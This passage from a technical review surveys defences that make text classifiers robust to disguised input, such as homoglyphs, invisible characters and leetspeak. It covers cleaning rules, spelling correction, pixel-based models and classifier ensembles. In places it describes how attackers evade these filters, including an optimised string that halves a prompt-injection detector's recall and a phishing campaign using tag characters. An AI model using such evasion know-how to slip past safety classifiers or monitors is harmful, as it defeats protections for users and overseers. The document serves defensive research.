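Each cleaning step relies on the earlier ones. For example, a simple spacing rule joins neighbouring single-character fragments. If an invisible character follows every letter, each fragment has two characters and the rule doesn't apply, so the invisible characters must be removed first.

Spelling correction should come last because correctors usually consider only words within one or two edits of the input. "Invoce" is one edit from "invoice", but with a Cyrillic "о" it is two edits away, and a corrector with a limit of one would miss the match. A corrector that runs before the spacing repair would receive "i", "n" and "v" as separate words, and might replace each with a different short word.

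Whether a program must repair spacing before folding homoglyphs depends on how it decides which letters are foreign. If it compares each letter with the main alphabet of the whole message, it can fold the Cyrillic "о" straight away. If it checks one word at a time for mixed alphabets, it has to repair the spacing first, because an "о" between two spaces counts as a word written entirely in Cyrillic, like the Russian word "о" ("about").

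### Gains from simple rules

*Baszta* reports results for a cleaner that needs no training. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs with the Latin letters they resemble, joins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters, and restores letters that were replaced by digits. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and ordinary numbers unchanged. The cleaned text then goes to a fine-tuned Polish BERT classifier with 124 million parameters, which can give a text any of five safety labels.

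The test used 520 Polish prompts and six perturbations. Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels, was 0.496 on the clean prompts. The flip rate here counts labels rather than texts, so it is a share of 5 × 520 = 2,600 decisions.

| Perturbation | Macro F1, uncleaned | Macro F1, cleaned | Labels flipped, uncleaned | Labels flipped, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
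| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Cleaning recovered about three quarters of the average loss in macro F1, but only about half of the loss under the heavy combination. The cleaner doesn't restore missing accents, so the scores in that row don't change.

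The paper warns that the test is a "partly closed loop", because the same team wrote both the perturbations and the rules that reverse them. A rule that replaces a known list of homoglyphs with ordinary letters will undo any homoglyph on that list. The classifier had also trained on texts with homoglyphs, leetspeak and missing accents, which may be why homoglyphs did so little damage even without cleaning. Repeated characters, which weren't among the changes used in training, did by far the most damage.

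The test can't show whether cleaning makes the classifier flag more harmless texts, because all 520 prompts are harmful. It also leaves open whether cleaning helps against invisible characters, which don't appear in the paper's descriptions of the six perturbations or in its list of cleaning rules. The team trained a TF-IDF classifier on words and character n-grams, which reached a macro F1 of 0.462 on the clean prompts. They published no results for it on perturbed prompts, so the paper can't show whether cleaning helps n-grams as much as it helps a transformer.

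In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) studied a Facebook classifier for engagement bait, meaning posts that ask readers to like, comment or share. They sorted the perturbations they found into ten types and wrote two cleaning rules that address five of them. One rule removes characters that alternate with the letters of a word, such as the full stops in "l.i.k.e" or zero-width characters between the letters. The other uses the Unicode confusables data to convert homoglyphs to basic Latin letters, and adds 38 combinations such as "/\\" for "A".

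In the test, a program applied one of the ten perturbations at random to every word longer than two characters. The scores are AUROC, where 0.5 equals random guessing.

| Features | Cleaning rules | Original posts | Perturbed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT | yes | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| fastText, trained on 10,000 posts | no | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| fastText, trained on 10,000 posts | yes | 0.792 | 0.751 |
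| Typo-tolerant word vectors | yes | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The rules helped both kinds of classifier and did no measurable harm on the original posts. They recovered 75% of the loss with fastText, which builds word vectors from character n-grams, but only 37% with BERT. A likely reason is that the BERT model was uncased, so its tokenizer normally deletes zero-width characters and accents itself. The rules therefore had less to repair, and much of the remaining damage came from typos and random spaces, which the rules don't address.

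For those remaining edits, Bhalerao and colleagues designed word vectors that depend directly on spelling. The method first compares a word with a few hundred index words. For two different words, the similarity is

length of the shorter word / Levenshtein distance.

If "office" is an index word, "invoice" and "invoce" both score 6/4 = 1.5 against it. If "voice" is also an index word, the typo lowers the score against it from 5/2 = 2.5 to 5/3 ≈ 1.7. A small neural network then turns the list of scores into a word vector, learning from the words that occur nearby. Among 100 dictionary words, the correlation between edit distance and vector distance was 0.77, compared with 0.05 for fastText.

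Yet typo tolerance did little to help the classifier. With cleaning, the typo-tolerant vectors lost 0.031 under perturbation and fastText lost 0.041, but fastText still scored much higher on the perturbed posts. The paper's summary compares its full pipeline with fastText without cleaning, which makes the new vectors look more important than they were, since most of the improvement came from the two simple cleaning rules.

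### Correcting spelling with a word recogniser

A typo could often have come from several words, and rules can't determine which one the writer meant. Bhalerao and colleagues list 26 dictionary entries one edit away from "like", including "bike", "lime" and "live". A corrector needs the rest of the sentence to choose among them.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* uses a neural word recogniser to correct text before it reaches the classifier. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, ignoring their order, so "invoice" and "invocie" have the same representation. A network that reads the sentence in both directions then predicts the correct word at each position. It learns from film reviews in which a program has added, dropped, swapped or replaced letters.

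The recogniser knows only 10,000 words, so it needs a fallback for the rest. The study tried three:

- Pass-through keeps the word as written.
- The background option asks a second recogniser, which learned about 78,000 words from a larger collection of reviews.
- The neutral option replaces the word with "a", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews when an attacker chooses the most damaging edits, along with results for After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker.

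| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Using the neutral word protected BERT best, although it left 10.6% of words wrong, against 6.9% for the background model. The study attributes this to lower sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs an attacker can force from the recogniser, divided by the number of edits tried. For classifiers such as BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. If hundreds of misspellings all turn into "a", the attacker can produce only one result from them, and it is fairly harmless.

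However, the neutral option can also replace correctly spelt names. In a second task, where BERT had to decide whether two sentences mean the same, this lowered accuracy on 200 unperturbed examples from 89.0% to 84.0%. Names of people and companies would cause a similar problem in billing mail.

### Giving similar words the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea of reducing the attacker's choices. It sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and replaces every word with the most frequent member of its cluster, rather than trying to recover the original word. A misspelling joins the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that resembles no known word becomes a blank. BERT then learns from and classifies only the replaced text.

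The clusters have to balance stability, which is high if all the typos of a word end up in the same cluster, against fidelity, which is high if different words stay distinguishable. Putting all words in a single cluster would make the system perfectly stable, but the classifier couldn't tell any of them apart. The aims conflict even for single typos. Swapping two letters turns "form" into "from", so full stability requires the two words to share a cluster, and the classifier can then no longer distinguish them.

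The method balances the aims by looking for clusters with a high value of

Φ = γ·Fid + (1 − γ)·Stab.

Stab is minus the average number of clusters that a word's typos can reach, weighted by the word's frequency. Fid falls when words share a cluster. Merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers Fid by 2pq/(p + q), so the drop is small if either word is rare. The constant γ sets the balance between Stab and Fid, and Jones and colleagues used 0.3.

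The researchers let the attacker make one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule, far too many to run through BERT. But most of these versions turn into the same few encoded sentences, so the researchers could check every outcome. In one of their six tasks, 66% of the texts had only one encoded version whatever the attacker did.

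| System | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first two attacked scores come from a limited search, so a more thorough attacker could push them lower. The 71.3% is the true worst case for this set of edits, but the method that achieves it lowers accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. That would be a heavy loss for a filter that mostly receives ordinary mail.

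### Edits outside the permitted range

Both spelling defences assume that the attacker follows the limits Abad Rocamora and colleagues list: the attacker edits each word at most once, doesn't change its first or last character, leaves words of fewer than four characters alone, and uses only lowercase English letters. These limits come from research on how people read scrambled words. A spammer has no reason to respect them if readers can still understand the message.

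Charmer, the attack described earlier, was tested against both defences on film reviews. With all five limits in place, it changed 70.3% of verdicts against the word recogniser and 1.0% against robust encodings. Without the limits, it changed 100% against either defence, and needed an average of 1.3 edits against the word recogniser. The researchers then lifted one limit at a time.

| Limit lifted | Success against the word recogniser | Success against robust encodings |
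|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| First character protected | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Last character protected | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Short words protected | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| No word edited twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |

The guarantee for robust encodings holds only for the edits its designers listed. An attacker who can also insert spaces, digits or punctuation marks can undo it almost completely. For example, a space splits a word in two, and the encoder treats the halves as separate words.

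Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the spelling defences alone, so their result doesn't show how well a full cleaning sequence would work. Steps before spelling correction could remove some of these edits, but others would probably get through, since no spacing rule reliably repairs "in voice" and a new first letter can turn one real word into another. As in Charmer's other tests, the attacker could also see the classifier's scores.

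### Damage to ordinary text

The first two steps are safest in a service that handles only English. Elsewhere, the characters they remove are often part of correct spelling.

| Text | Careless rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | Delete every zero-width non-joiner | Some words turn into other words |
| Sinhala and other Indic scripts | Delete every zero-width joiner | Some letter clusters take the wrong shape |
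| Russian | Turn every Cyrillic look-alike into a Latin letter | "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| Japanese | Delete every variation selector | Personal names lose their registered form |
| Emoji | Delete selectors, joiners and tag characters | Family emoji split into separate people, and the flag of Wales becomes a black flag |

Narrower rules avoid most of this damage. A cleaner can keep non-joiners between Persian letters, keep variation selectors in the sequences that Unicode lists or registers, and replace Cyrillic letters with Latin lookalikes only in words that also contain Latin letters.

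However, each exception leaves room for evasion. Unicode lists the digits 0 to 9 as characters that can take the emoji selector, so someone could put a selector after every digit of an amount and the cleaner would keep all the selectors. Folding only words that mix alphabets misses a word written entirely in look-alikes. Folding every word into the message's main alphabet would catch it, but would also corrupt a Russian name in an English email.

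The later steps can damage English too. Joining single letters turns the list "a b c" into one word, and a rule that removed every repeated letter would turn "bill" into "bil". Little is known about how often such errors change a classifier's output. *Baszta* tested Polish prompts, and Bhalerao and colleagues tested English posts. Neither study measured how cleaning affects text in other scripts.

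Some people also disguise their writing for good reasons. Bhalerao and colleagues point out that users in repressive countries may alter their text to escape surveillance. They urge anyone who uses their methods to consider whom the filter will expose.

Even when cleaning works perfectly, it destroys the evidence that someone altered the text. A variation selector in the middle of "invoice" has no ordinary purpose, so a filter that deletes it without keeping a record loses a strong hint about the sender.

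### Flagging altered text

A filter can use that hint by treating unusual characters as a warning sign. The simplest check looks for particular characters or for words that mix alphabets. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a more general measure, the average number of characters per token:

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens.

Tokenizers have long tokens for common strings, so ordinary English has a high number of characters per token (CPT). In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's tokenizer split a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, a CPT of 4.8. After a cipher replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, a CPT of 2.1.

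The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts and made five encoded versions of each, using that cipher, leetspeak, reversed text, binary code and Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. The best thresholds for four current tokenizers ranged from 2.69 to 2.92. Flagging every text below the threshold separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. The check takes almost no extra computation where a language model will tokenize the text anyway.

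These results are for texts encoded from start to finish. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test isolated typos, homoglyphs or invisible characters, and a calculation with the billing message suggests that they wouldn't be detectable from the average. That message ("Please pay the attached invoice by Friday.") has 42 characters. The token counts below use the small invented vocabulary from the section on tokenizers.

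| Form of "invoice" in the message | Characters | Tokens | CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Typo (invoce) | 41 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Variation selector after the "o" | 43 | 13 | 3.3 |

All three values are above the thresholds. For texts that are only partly encoded, the researchers suggest computing the CPT in a moving window of, for example, five tokens. A window over the word broken by the selector would have a CPT of about 1, so the filter would flag it. The typo would still pass, because the longer words next to it keep the average of every window above 3. Short windows may also flag unusual names, product codes and foreign words. The paper gives an example of the method but no error rate.

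A second difficulty is that ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has a low CPT, so the basic measure doesn't distinguish it from encoded English. The proposed remedy is to add a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which splits most characters in these scripts into several meaningless pieces. If the decoded pieces add up to more characters than the text contains, the filter treats the script as non-Latin and ignores the low CPT. This reduces false alarms, but the method then can't detect disguised Chinese or Arabic, which the study didn't cover.

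### Tag characters in phishing mail

Phishers have already used invisible characters on a large scale. In September, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that offered business loans and credit lines. The senders put one invisible tag character inside words such as "funding". Readers saw the normal word, but a program received "fun", the tag version of a space, and "ding".

Microsoft's researchers wrote a search for tag characters in email to find hidden instructions to AI systems. The first version also reported harmless messages with the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. Once the search ignored those flags, most of the remaining messages came from security companies and researchers who were forwarding or testing text with tag characters.

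The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The campaign nearly stopped every weekend, and its heavy use of tag characters ended after 15 May. The messages contained no hidden instructions, so the characters served only to break up words.

Microsoft recommends deleting or normalising invisible characters before any program searches the text for suspicious words. A program that decodes tag characters to reveal hidden messages would turn a tag space inside "funding" into an ordinary space, producing "fun ding", whereas deleting the character restores the word. A filter that also looks for hidden instructions can decode a separate copy of the text.

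The company also advises treating tag characters as a strong warning sign, since ordinary mail rarely contains them outside the three flags. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that relayed most of the mail, said it had tested the technique on its own moderation systems. It said the systems gave messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as clean versions, and treated heavy use of such characters as suspicious in itself.

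Over 99% of the messages triggered some layer of Microsoft's protection that didn't depend on spotting the tag characters. These layers include checks on sender and link reputation, authentication checks, text classifiers, and software that reads the words from a picture of the message. Invisible characters don't affect that software because they don't appear in the picture.

This percentage describes the whole system. Microsoft doesn't report how many messages its text classifiers caught by themselves, or how many they would have caught if the words had been intact, so the case doesn't show how much the tag characters helped the senders. Even a 1% miss rate across the whole system would have let through about 24,000 messages on the peak day.

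## Can the classifier itself be made more robust?

Cleaning misses some edits, so the classifier also needs to handle text that still contains them. Developers can train it on perturbed text, split the text into different units, give it an image of the text, or use a large language model's internal activations as its input. They can also run two different classifiers side by side.

### Training on perturbed text

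Embedding models learn from pairs of related texts, and a perturbed copy can serve as one half of a pair. The usual contrastive objective takes a batch of pairs and compares each text with its own partner and with everyone else's. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the embeddings of the two texts in pair i, the loss for that pair is

ℓᵢ = −ln( exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ),

where the sum covers all the partners in the batch and τ is a small constant, such as 0.05. Suppose that uᵢ is the clean invoice message, vᵢ is a misspelt copy, and the batch contains one other partner. If the message has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its copy and 0.4 to the other text, the loss is only 0.02. If the values are 0.4 and 0.5, the loss is 2.1, and training moves the copy closer and the other text further away. The formula has no term for spelling, so this happens only if the pairs include misspelt copies.

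Tao and colleagues trained two BERT models with this objective. For one, they replaced half the pairs of related sentences with pairs that matched a clean text to a copy containing random wrong characters. With 10% of characters replaced, the model kept 59% of its clean score, up from 52%, and the decay rate k fell from 8.4 to 6.2. A mixture of character noise, deleted words and keyboard typos lowered k to 5.8 and preserved robustness to deleted words.

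The training therefore recovered about a seventh of the loss, with what the researchers call a small drop in performance on clean text. The choice of model can matter as much, since gtr-t5-base and the character-based CANINE did better than this without the training.

Adding the noise after training worked badly. When the team fine-tuned the last four layers of a trained model on noisy pairs, the model's noise measurements improved, but its task accuracy fell to almost zero. A learning rate ten times smaller prevented this, but the gain on film reviews was only five to eight points.

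Tao and colleagues also trained two language models to classify texts, with and without noisy training examples. They write that accuracy on clean text stayed essentially the same, but their figures vary more than that suggests. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary training, then after noisy training.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
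| 1.5 billion parameters, news topics | 67%, 68% | 67%, 69% | 46%, 59% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, film reviews | 90%, 87% | 79%, 77% | 57%, 62% |
| 7 billion parameters, news topics | 76%, 72% | 76%, 73% | 61%, 66% |
| 7 billion parameters, film reviews | 91%, 91% | 83%, 88% | 55%, 74% |

Noisy training helped in all four cases at the highest noise level, but in only two at 10% noise. It could do more harm than good for a filter that mostly receives clean or lightly misspelt mail.

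The gains carry over better to new kinds of edit when these resemble the edits used in training. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam classifiers on text messages with some types of edit and tested them on messages with others. Robustness carried over almost completely within a family of edits, with a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points, but homoglyphs that were absent from training left a gap of 19.8 points. Tokenization may explain the difference. Training on swapped and missing letters exposes a model to many odd combinations of Latin word pieces, but not to the tokens for Cyrillic letters.

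The team made its altered training examples from spam in the test set, so a classifier may have trained on altered versions of messages it was later tested on. That could make the trained classifiers look more robust than they are. Spammers could exploit the weakness in practice, because homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact when the researchers sent small batches of messages between real phones.

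In 2019, *Text Processing Like Humans Do* trained models on one set of visually similar replacements and tested them on another. With half the characters replaced, this training raised the score for marking phrases in a sentence by 17 points, where 100 is the score on clean text. Training with random replacements also helped, though less, but it didn't help a model that converts spelling to pronunciation, where every letter matters. Training on perturbed text seems to teach a model both to tolerate damaged input in general and to read particular characters, but only the general tolerance carries over to new replacements.

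Another method adds the noise to the vectors instead of the text. During training, it shifts each embedding a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) shows why this protects poorly against typos: most word replacements stay within that short distance, but many character edits break a token and land well outside it. The paper's remedy is to list every version z of a text x that differs by one character and train on the one with the largest

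g·(E(z) − E(x)),

where E gives the embedding and g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the embedding goes straight into a linear classifier, this picks the edit with the worst w·Δ in the flip condition. For deeper models it is an approximation that becomes less reliable with distance, and character edits are exactly the ones that move an embedding far.

Some methods add a penalty to the training objective rather than adding new examples. According to *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), these methods tend to work only against the attack they target. For instance, a penalty that keeps synonyms close together doesn't protect against misspellings.

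### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads single characters or bytes, such as CANINE or ByT5, does not split words into pieces, so an altered character cannot change the split. If a Cyrillic "о" replaces the Latin one in "invoice", the other six bytes stay the same.

However, the model still receives a Cyrillic "о" as the bytes D0 BE rather than the 6F of a Latin "o", and those values don't indicate that the letters look alike. It can learn this only from training texts in which the Cyrillic letter replaces the Latin one. Invisible characters are also ordinary input. A variation selector takes three bytes in UTF-8, so putting one in each of the six gaps in "invoice" turns 7 bytes into 25. The original letters remain in order, and the model could learn to skip the selectors, but again only from examples.

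Reading bytes also makes the input several times longer. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping the ordinary tokenizer and changing only the table of token vectors. The method replaces each token's learned vector with a code computed from the token's bytes. The code has one entry for every combination of a byte value and a position in the token. For a token with L bytes, L entries are 1/√L and the rest are zero. A learned projection then converts the code to the model's usual vector size.

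Tokens with the same bytes in the same positions therefore start out similar. The cosine similarity of two codes is the number of matching positions divided by √(LM), where L and M are the codes' lengths. The next table uses this formula to compare "invoice" with its altered forms, as if each form were a single token.

| Form | Bytes | Matching places | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter (invpice) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
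| Swapped letters (invocie) | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Missing letter (invoce) | 6 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Variation selector after "o" | 10 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Cyrillic "о" | 8 | 3 | 0.40 |

A wrong letter does little harm, but any edit that changes the number of bytes shifts everything after it. Homoglyphs and variation selectors, the two edits a reader can't see, do the most damage.

In practice, the tokenizer usually splits the altered word before the codes are applied. With the small invented vocabulary used earlier, "invoce" becomes "in", "vo" and "ce". Places are counted from the start of each token, so only "in" shares anything with the code for "invoice".

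Shravan tested the method on two language models with 124 million parameters, one with ordinary token vectors and one with the new codes. The test used 110 short prompts and a copy of each with one misspelt word. The average cosine similarity between a model's final vectors for the clean and misspelt prompts was 0.857 with ordinary vectors and 0.879 with the codes. The most likely next token stayed the same for 47.3% of the prompts with ordinary vectors and 55.5% with the codes. This difference of nine prompts could be chance, since it comes from one trained model of each type.

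The models generate text rather than classify it, and Shravan did not test homoglyphs or invisible characters. The method also makes unrelated words similar if they share letters. For example, "compute" and "commute" have a similarity of 0.86. Later layers have to use context to tell the two words apart, including when one is a typo for the other.

### Models that read an image of the text

A model that receives text only as images can't treat two texts differently if they look identical. Rendering text as images therefore gives the same guarantee as perfect cleaning, without a list of characters to delete.

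*Text Processing Like Humans Do* contains an early, partial version of this idea. Each character is drawn as a 24-by-24-pixel image, and the 576 brightness values become its vector. A Cyrillic "о" therefore gets the same vector as a Latin "o" if the font draws them identically. An invisible character would still take up a place in the sequence, as a blank image. The experiments replaced letters rather than inserting invisible characters, and covered only the first 30,000 Unicode characters, a range that ends before the variation selectors.

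These visual vectors helped greatly with pronunciation but slightly lowered the scores for labelling parts of speech and phrases. They worked best when combined with training on perturbed text. With half the characters replaced, the combination raised the part-of-speech score by about 20 points, compared with 12 for the training alone. For classifying toxic comments, a simple rule that replaced each unusual character with the most similar ordinary one worked better than the combination.

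Newer models render the whole text as an image, split it into small patches and process the patches as other transformers process tokens. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT, which was pretrained on similar English texts. They fine-tuned both on 24,000 clean examples per task and then added realistic typing errors to the test texts. The table shows accuracy at different error rates, with RoBERTa for reference.

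| Model | Film reviews, clean | 10% | 40% | Whether one sentence follows from another, clean | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% | 87.5% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% | 91.6% | 86.1% | 83.2% | 77.4% | 67.2% |
| PIXEL | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 61.1% | 57.8% |

PIXEL lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on film reviews at the highest error rate, while BERT lost 20.4%. One reason is that the errors broke words into more tokens, which lengthened BERT's input by about 30%, but left the number of image patches in PIXEL's input almost unchanged.

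PIXEL lost a smaller share of its accuracy than RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was more accurate at every error rate on both tasks. PIXEL was more accurate than BERT only on film reviews with 40% errors. A developer who wants the most accurate classifier for misspelt text would therefore choose RoBERTa from this table.

PIXEL was also much harder to train than BERT. At one learning rate, nine of ten PIXEL training runs succeeded, but at a slightly higher rate none did. BERT succeeded in all 60 runs across six rates. In a longer comparison, PIXEL typically needed 21 passes through the training data to reach its best accuracy, and BERT needed three. With only 2,000 labelled film reviews, PIXEL reached 66% accuracy and BERT reached 90%.

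Many embedding-based filters keep the embedding model fixed and train only the classifier on top. PIXEL performs poorly in this setup. Tang and colleagues measured 66.7% for PIXEL on film reviews, compared with 86.1% for BERT.

Their test used typing errors, which change the image. The homoglyph tests come from other tasks. *MIXAR* (2026) presents language models that generate text from images of text. When an attack replaced 10% of the letters that have a look-alike, these models kept 54% to 83% of their accuracy on clean text, while models with ordinary tokenizers kept 26% to 56%. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) reports a similar advantage in speech synthesis.

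| Words wrong in the synthesised speech | Text input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% homoglyphs | 27% | 5% |
| 100% homoglyphs | 120% | 35% |
| 10% leetspeak | 15% | 10% |
| 100% leetspeak | 101% | 77% |

The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Image input helps much more with homoglyphs than with leetspeak, as expected, since a 3 is easy to tell from an "e". *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a paper on finding spoken keywords, also reports fewer errors with images than with characters at every level of both kinds of edit.

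Accuracy still fell somewhat, so some homoglyphs must look slightly different from the original characters in the font that the model uses. Identical images would have left accuracy unchanged. Small differences in an image can evidently still cause errors, and *When Vision Fails* (2023) presents deliberate attacks of this kind. Reading text as images therefore replaces one weakness with another.

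No published test appears to measure how a pixel-based text classifier handles variation selectors. Such a classifier is certain to ignore an invisible character only if the software that draws the text leaves no trace of it, and a zero-width space can leave one at the end of a line. How the model divides the text also matters. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word as a separate image. Its noise tests assumed that the altered sentence splits into the same units as the clean one, so they don't show what happens when an edit breaks a word apart.

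A simpler design runs text recognition on the image, as one layer of Microsoft's mail protection does, and classifies the recognized text. Seth and colleagues note that this also filters out near-identical homoglyphs, but that recognition software transcribes visible substitutions as they appear. One system returned "Mex!(0" unchanged, although people read it as "Mexico".

### Classifiers on the deeper layers of a language model

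Large language models often work out what a misspelt word means as they process it, so their later layers may depend less on spelling than their first ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this for prompt injection in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*. They ran prompts through Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, and took the last token's vector at different layers. They reduced each vector from 2,560 numbers to 128 and trained a linear classifier to separate attacks from harmless prompts.

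To find the most useful layer, they first looked for the one that determines whether the model follows the attack. While the model was following an injected instruction, they replaced its vector at one layer with the average vector from runs in which it had refused. Replacing the vector at layers up to 18 had little effect, but replacing it at layer 24 made the model refuse in about 92% of cases. A classifier at layer 24 also detected attacks best.

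| Layer | AUROC | Recall on leetspeak attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% |
| 36 | 0.892 | 100% |

The AUROC figures come from a hard test, in which the harmless prompts used vocabulary typical of attacks. The layer 24 classifier also caught every attack disguised with leetspeak, zero-width spaces, synonyms, inserted noise or Base64. The first-layer classifier failed on leetspeak because that layer still mostly reflects the tokens themselves.

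Full recall is less impressive here because Wen and colleagues report no false-positive rate for harmless prompts disguised in the same ways. A classifier that flagged all strange-looking text would also catch every leetspeak attack. The synonym results make it less likely that the classifier works this way, since synonyms don't look strange. Most of the prompts were also synthetic, in English and written around a single customer-service role.

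The team then tested an attacker with full access to the model and the classifier. The attacker added a computer-optimised string to each prompt, which lowered the classifier's score while the model still obeyed the injection. For comparison, the team ran the same prompts through a separate text classifier from ProtectAI. Both classifiers used thresholds that allowed 5% false positives.

| Classifier | Recall, plain attacks | Recall, with the optimised string |
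|---|---|---|
| Layer 24 | 100% | 47.5% |
| ProtectAI's text classifier | 62.5% | 60.0% |

The deeper vector therefore depends much less on spelling, but a change that meets the flip condition can still push it across the boundary. Wen and colleagues recommend it as an additional signal, not as a defence on its own.

The classifier adds almost no computation if the language model has to process the text anyway, but a mail filter would have to run a four-billion-parameter model on every message, which takes far more computation than an ordinary embedding model. The best layer also differs between models, and the method for finding it relies on a model that either obeys or refuses. A billing filter has no such behaviour to measure, so its developer would have to compare the layers on labelled mail.

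### Combining n-grams with embeddings

A character n-gram classifier and an embedding-based one have different weak points. Rewording tends to defeat the first and a few homoglyphs the second, so a filter could run both and flag a message if either one does. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the target texts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

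Suppose the n-gram classifier misses 20% of perturbed billing mail and the embedding-based one misses 30%. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only 6% gets past both. If ρ is 0.5, 15% gets past both. In the worst case, the embedding-based classifier misses every message that the n-gram classifier misses, so adding it doesn't help.

Two classifiers' misses are close to independent when they have unrelated causes, such as a homoglyph in one message and an unusual phrase in another. They become correlated when one edit harms both classifiers. For example, invisible characters between all the letters harm both if the tokenizer keeps them. Shared training data also makes misses correlated, because a type of billing mail missing from the data is new to both classifiers.

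Using two classifiers can increase false positives. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless mail, the pair flags between 1% and 2%. For a service with a million harmless messages a day, that is up to 10,000 extra mistakes daily. Correlation between the classifiers helps here, because a harmless message that both flag counts only once. To keep the total at 1%, the developer usually has to raise both thresholds, which lowers the recall of each classifier.

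The string optimised against the layer 24 classifier hardly affected the text classifier, so flagging a prompt when either classifier flagged it would have caught at least 60% of the attacks, or 79% if the two classifiers' misses were independent. But the pair's false-positive rate could have been as high as 10%, and an attacker who knows about both classifiers can optimise against both.

Salman and colleagues compared three rules for combining spam classifiers with different architectures and tokenizers. They chose this variety because earlier research had found that the tokenizer has the most influence on whether an edit that misleads one model also misleads another. The next table shows how the three rules would perform with three independent classifiers, each with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

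| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if at least one classifier does | 97% | 3.0% |
| Flag if at least two do | 78% | 0.03% |
| Flag if all three do | 34% | 0.0001% |

Real classifiers make correlated mistakes, so the differences would be smaller in practice. In the researchers' tests on altered spam, flagging a message on a single classifier's vote was the most robust rule, especially when one of the classifiers had trained on perturbed messages, but it also produced more false positives. The researchers therefore recommend one setting for traffic such as bank messages and one-time passwords, where wrongly blocking a message is more harmful, and another for traffic with a lot of marketing.

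They found majority voting fragile against altered messages, and averaging the classifiers' probabilities has a similar weakness. Suppose a homoglyph lowers the embedding-based classifier's probability for the invoice message to 0.05, while the n-gram classifier still gives 0.70. The average is 0.375, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 misses a message that the n-gram classifier alone would have caught. Learning the weights from clean text can make this worse, because the classifier that does better on clean text gets more weight. A developer needs perturbed examples of both billing mail and harmless mail to set the weights.
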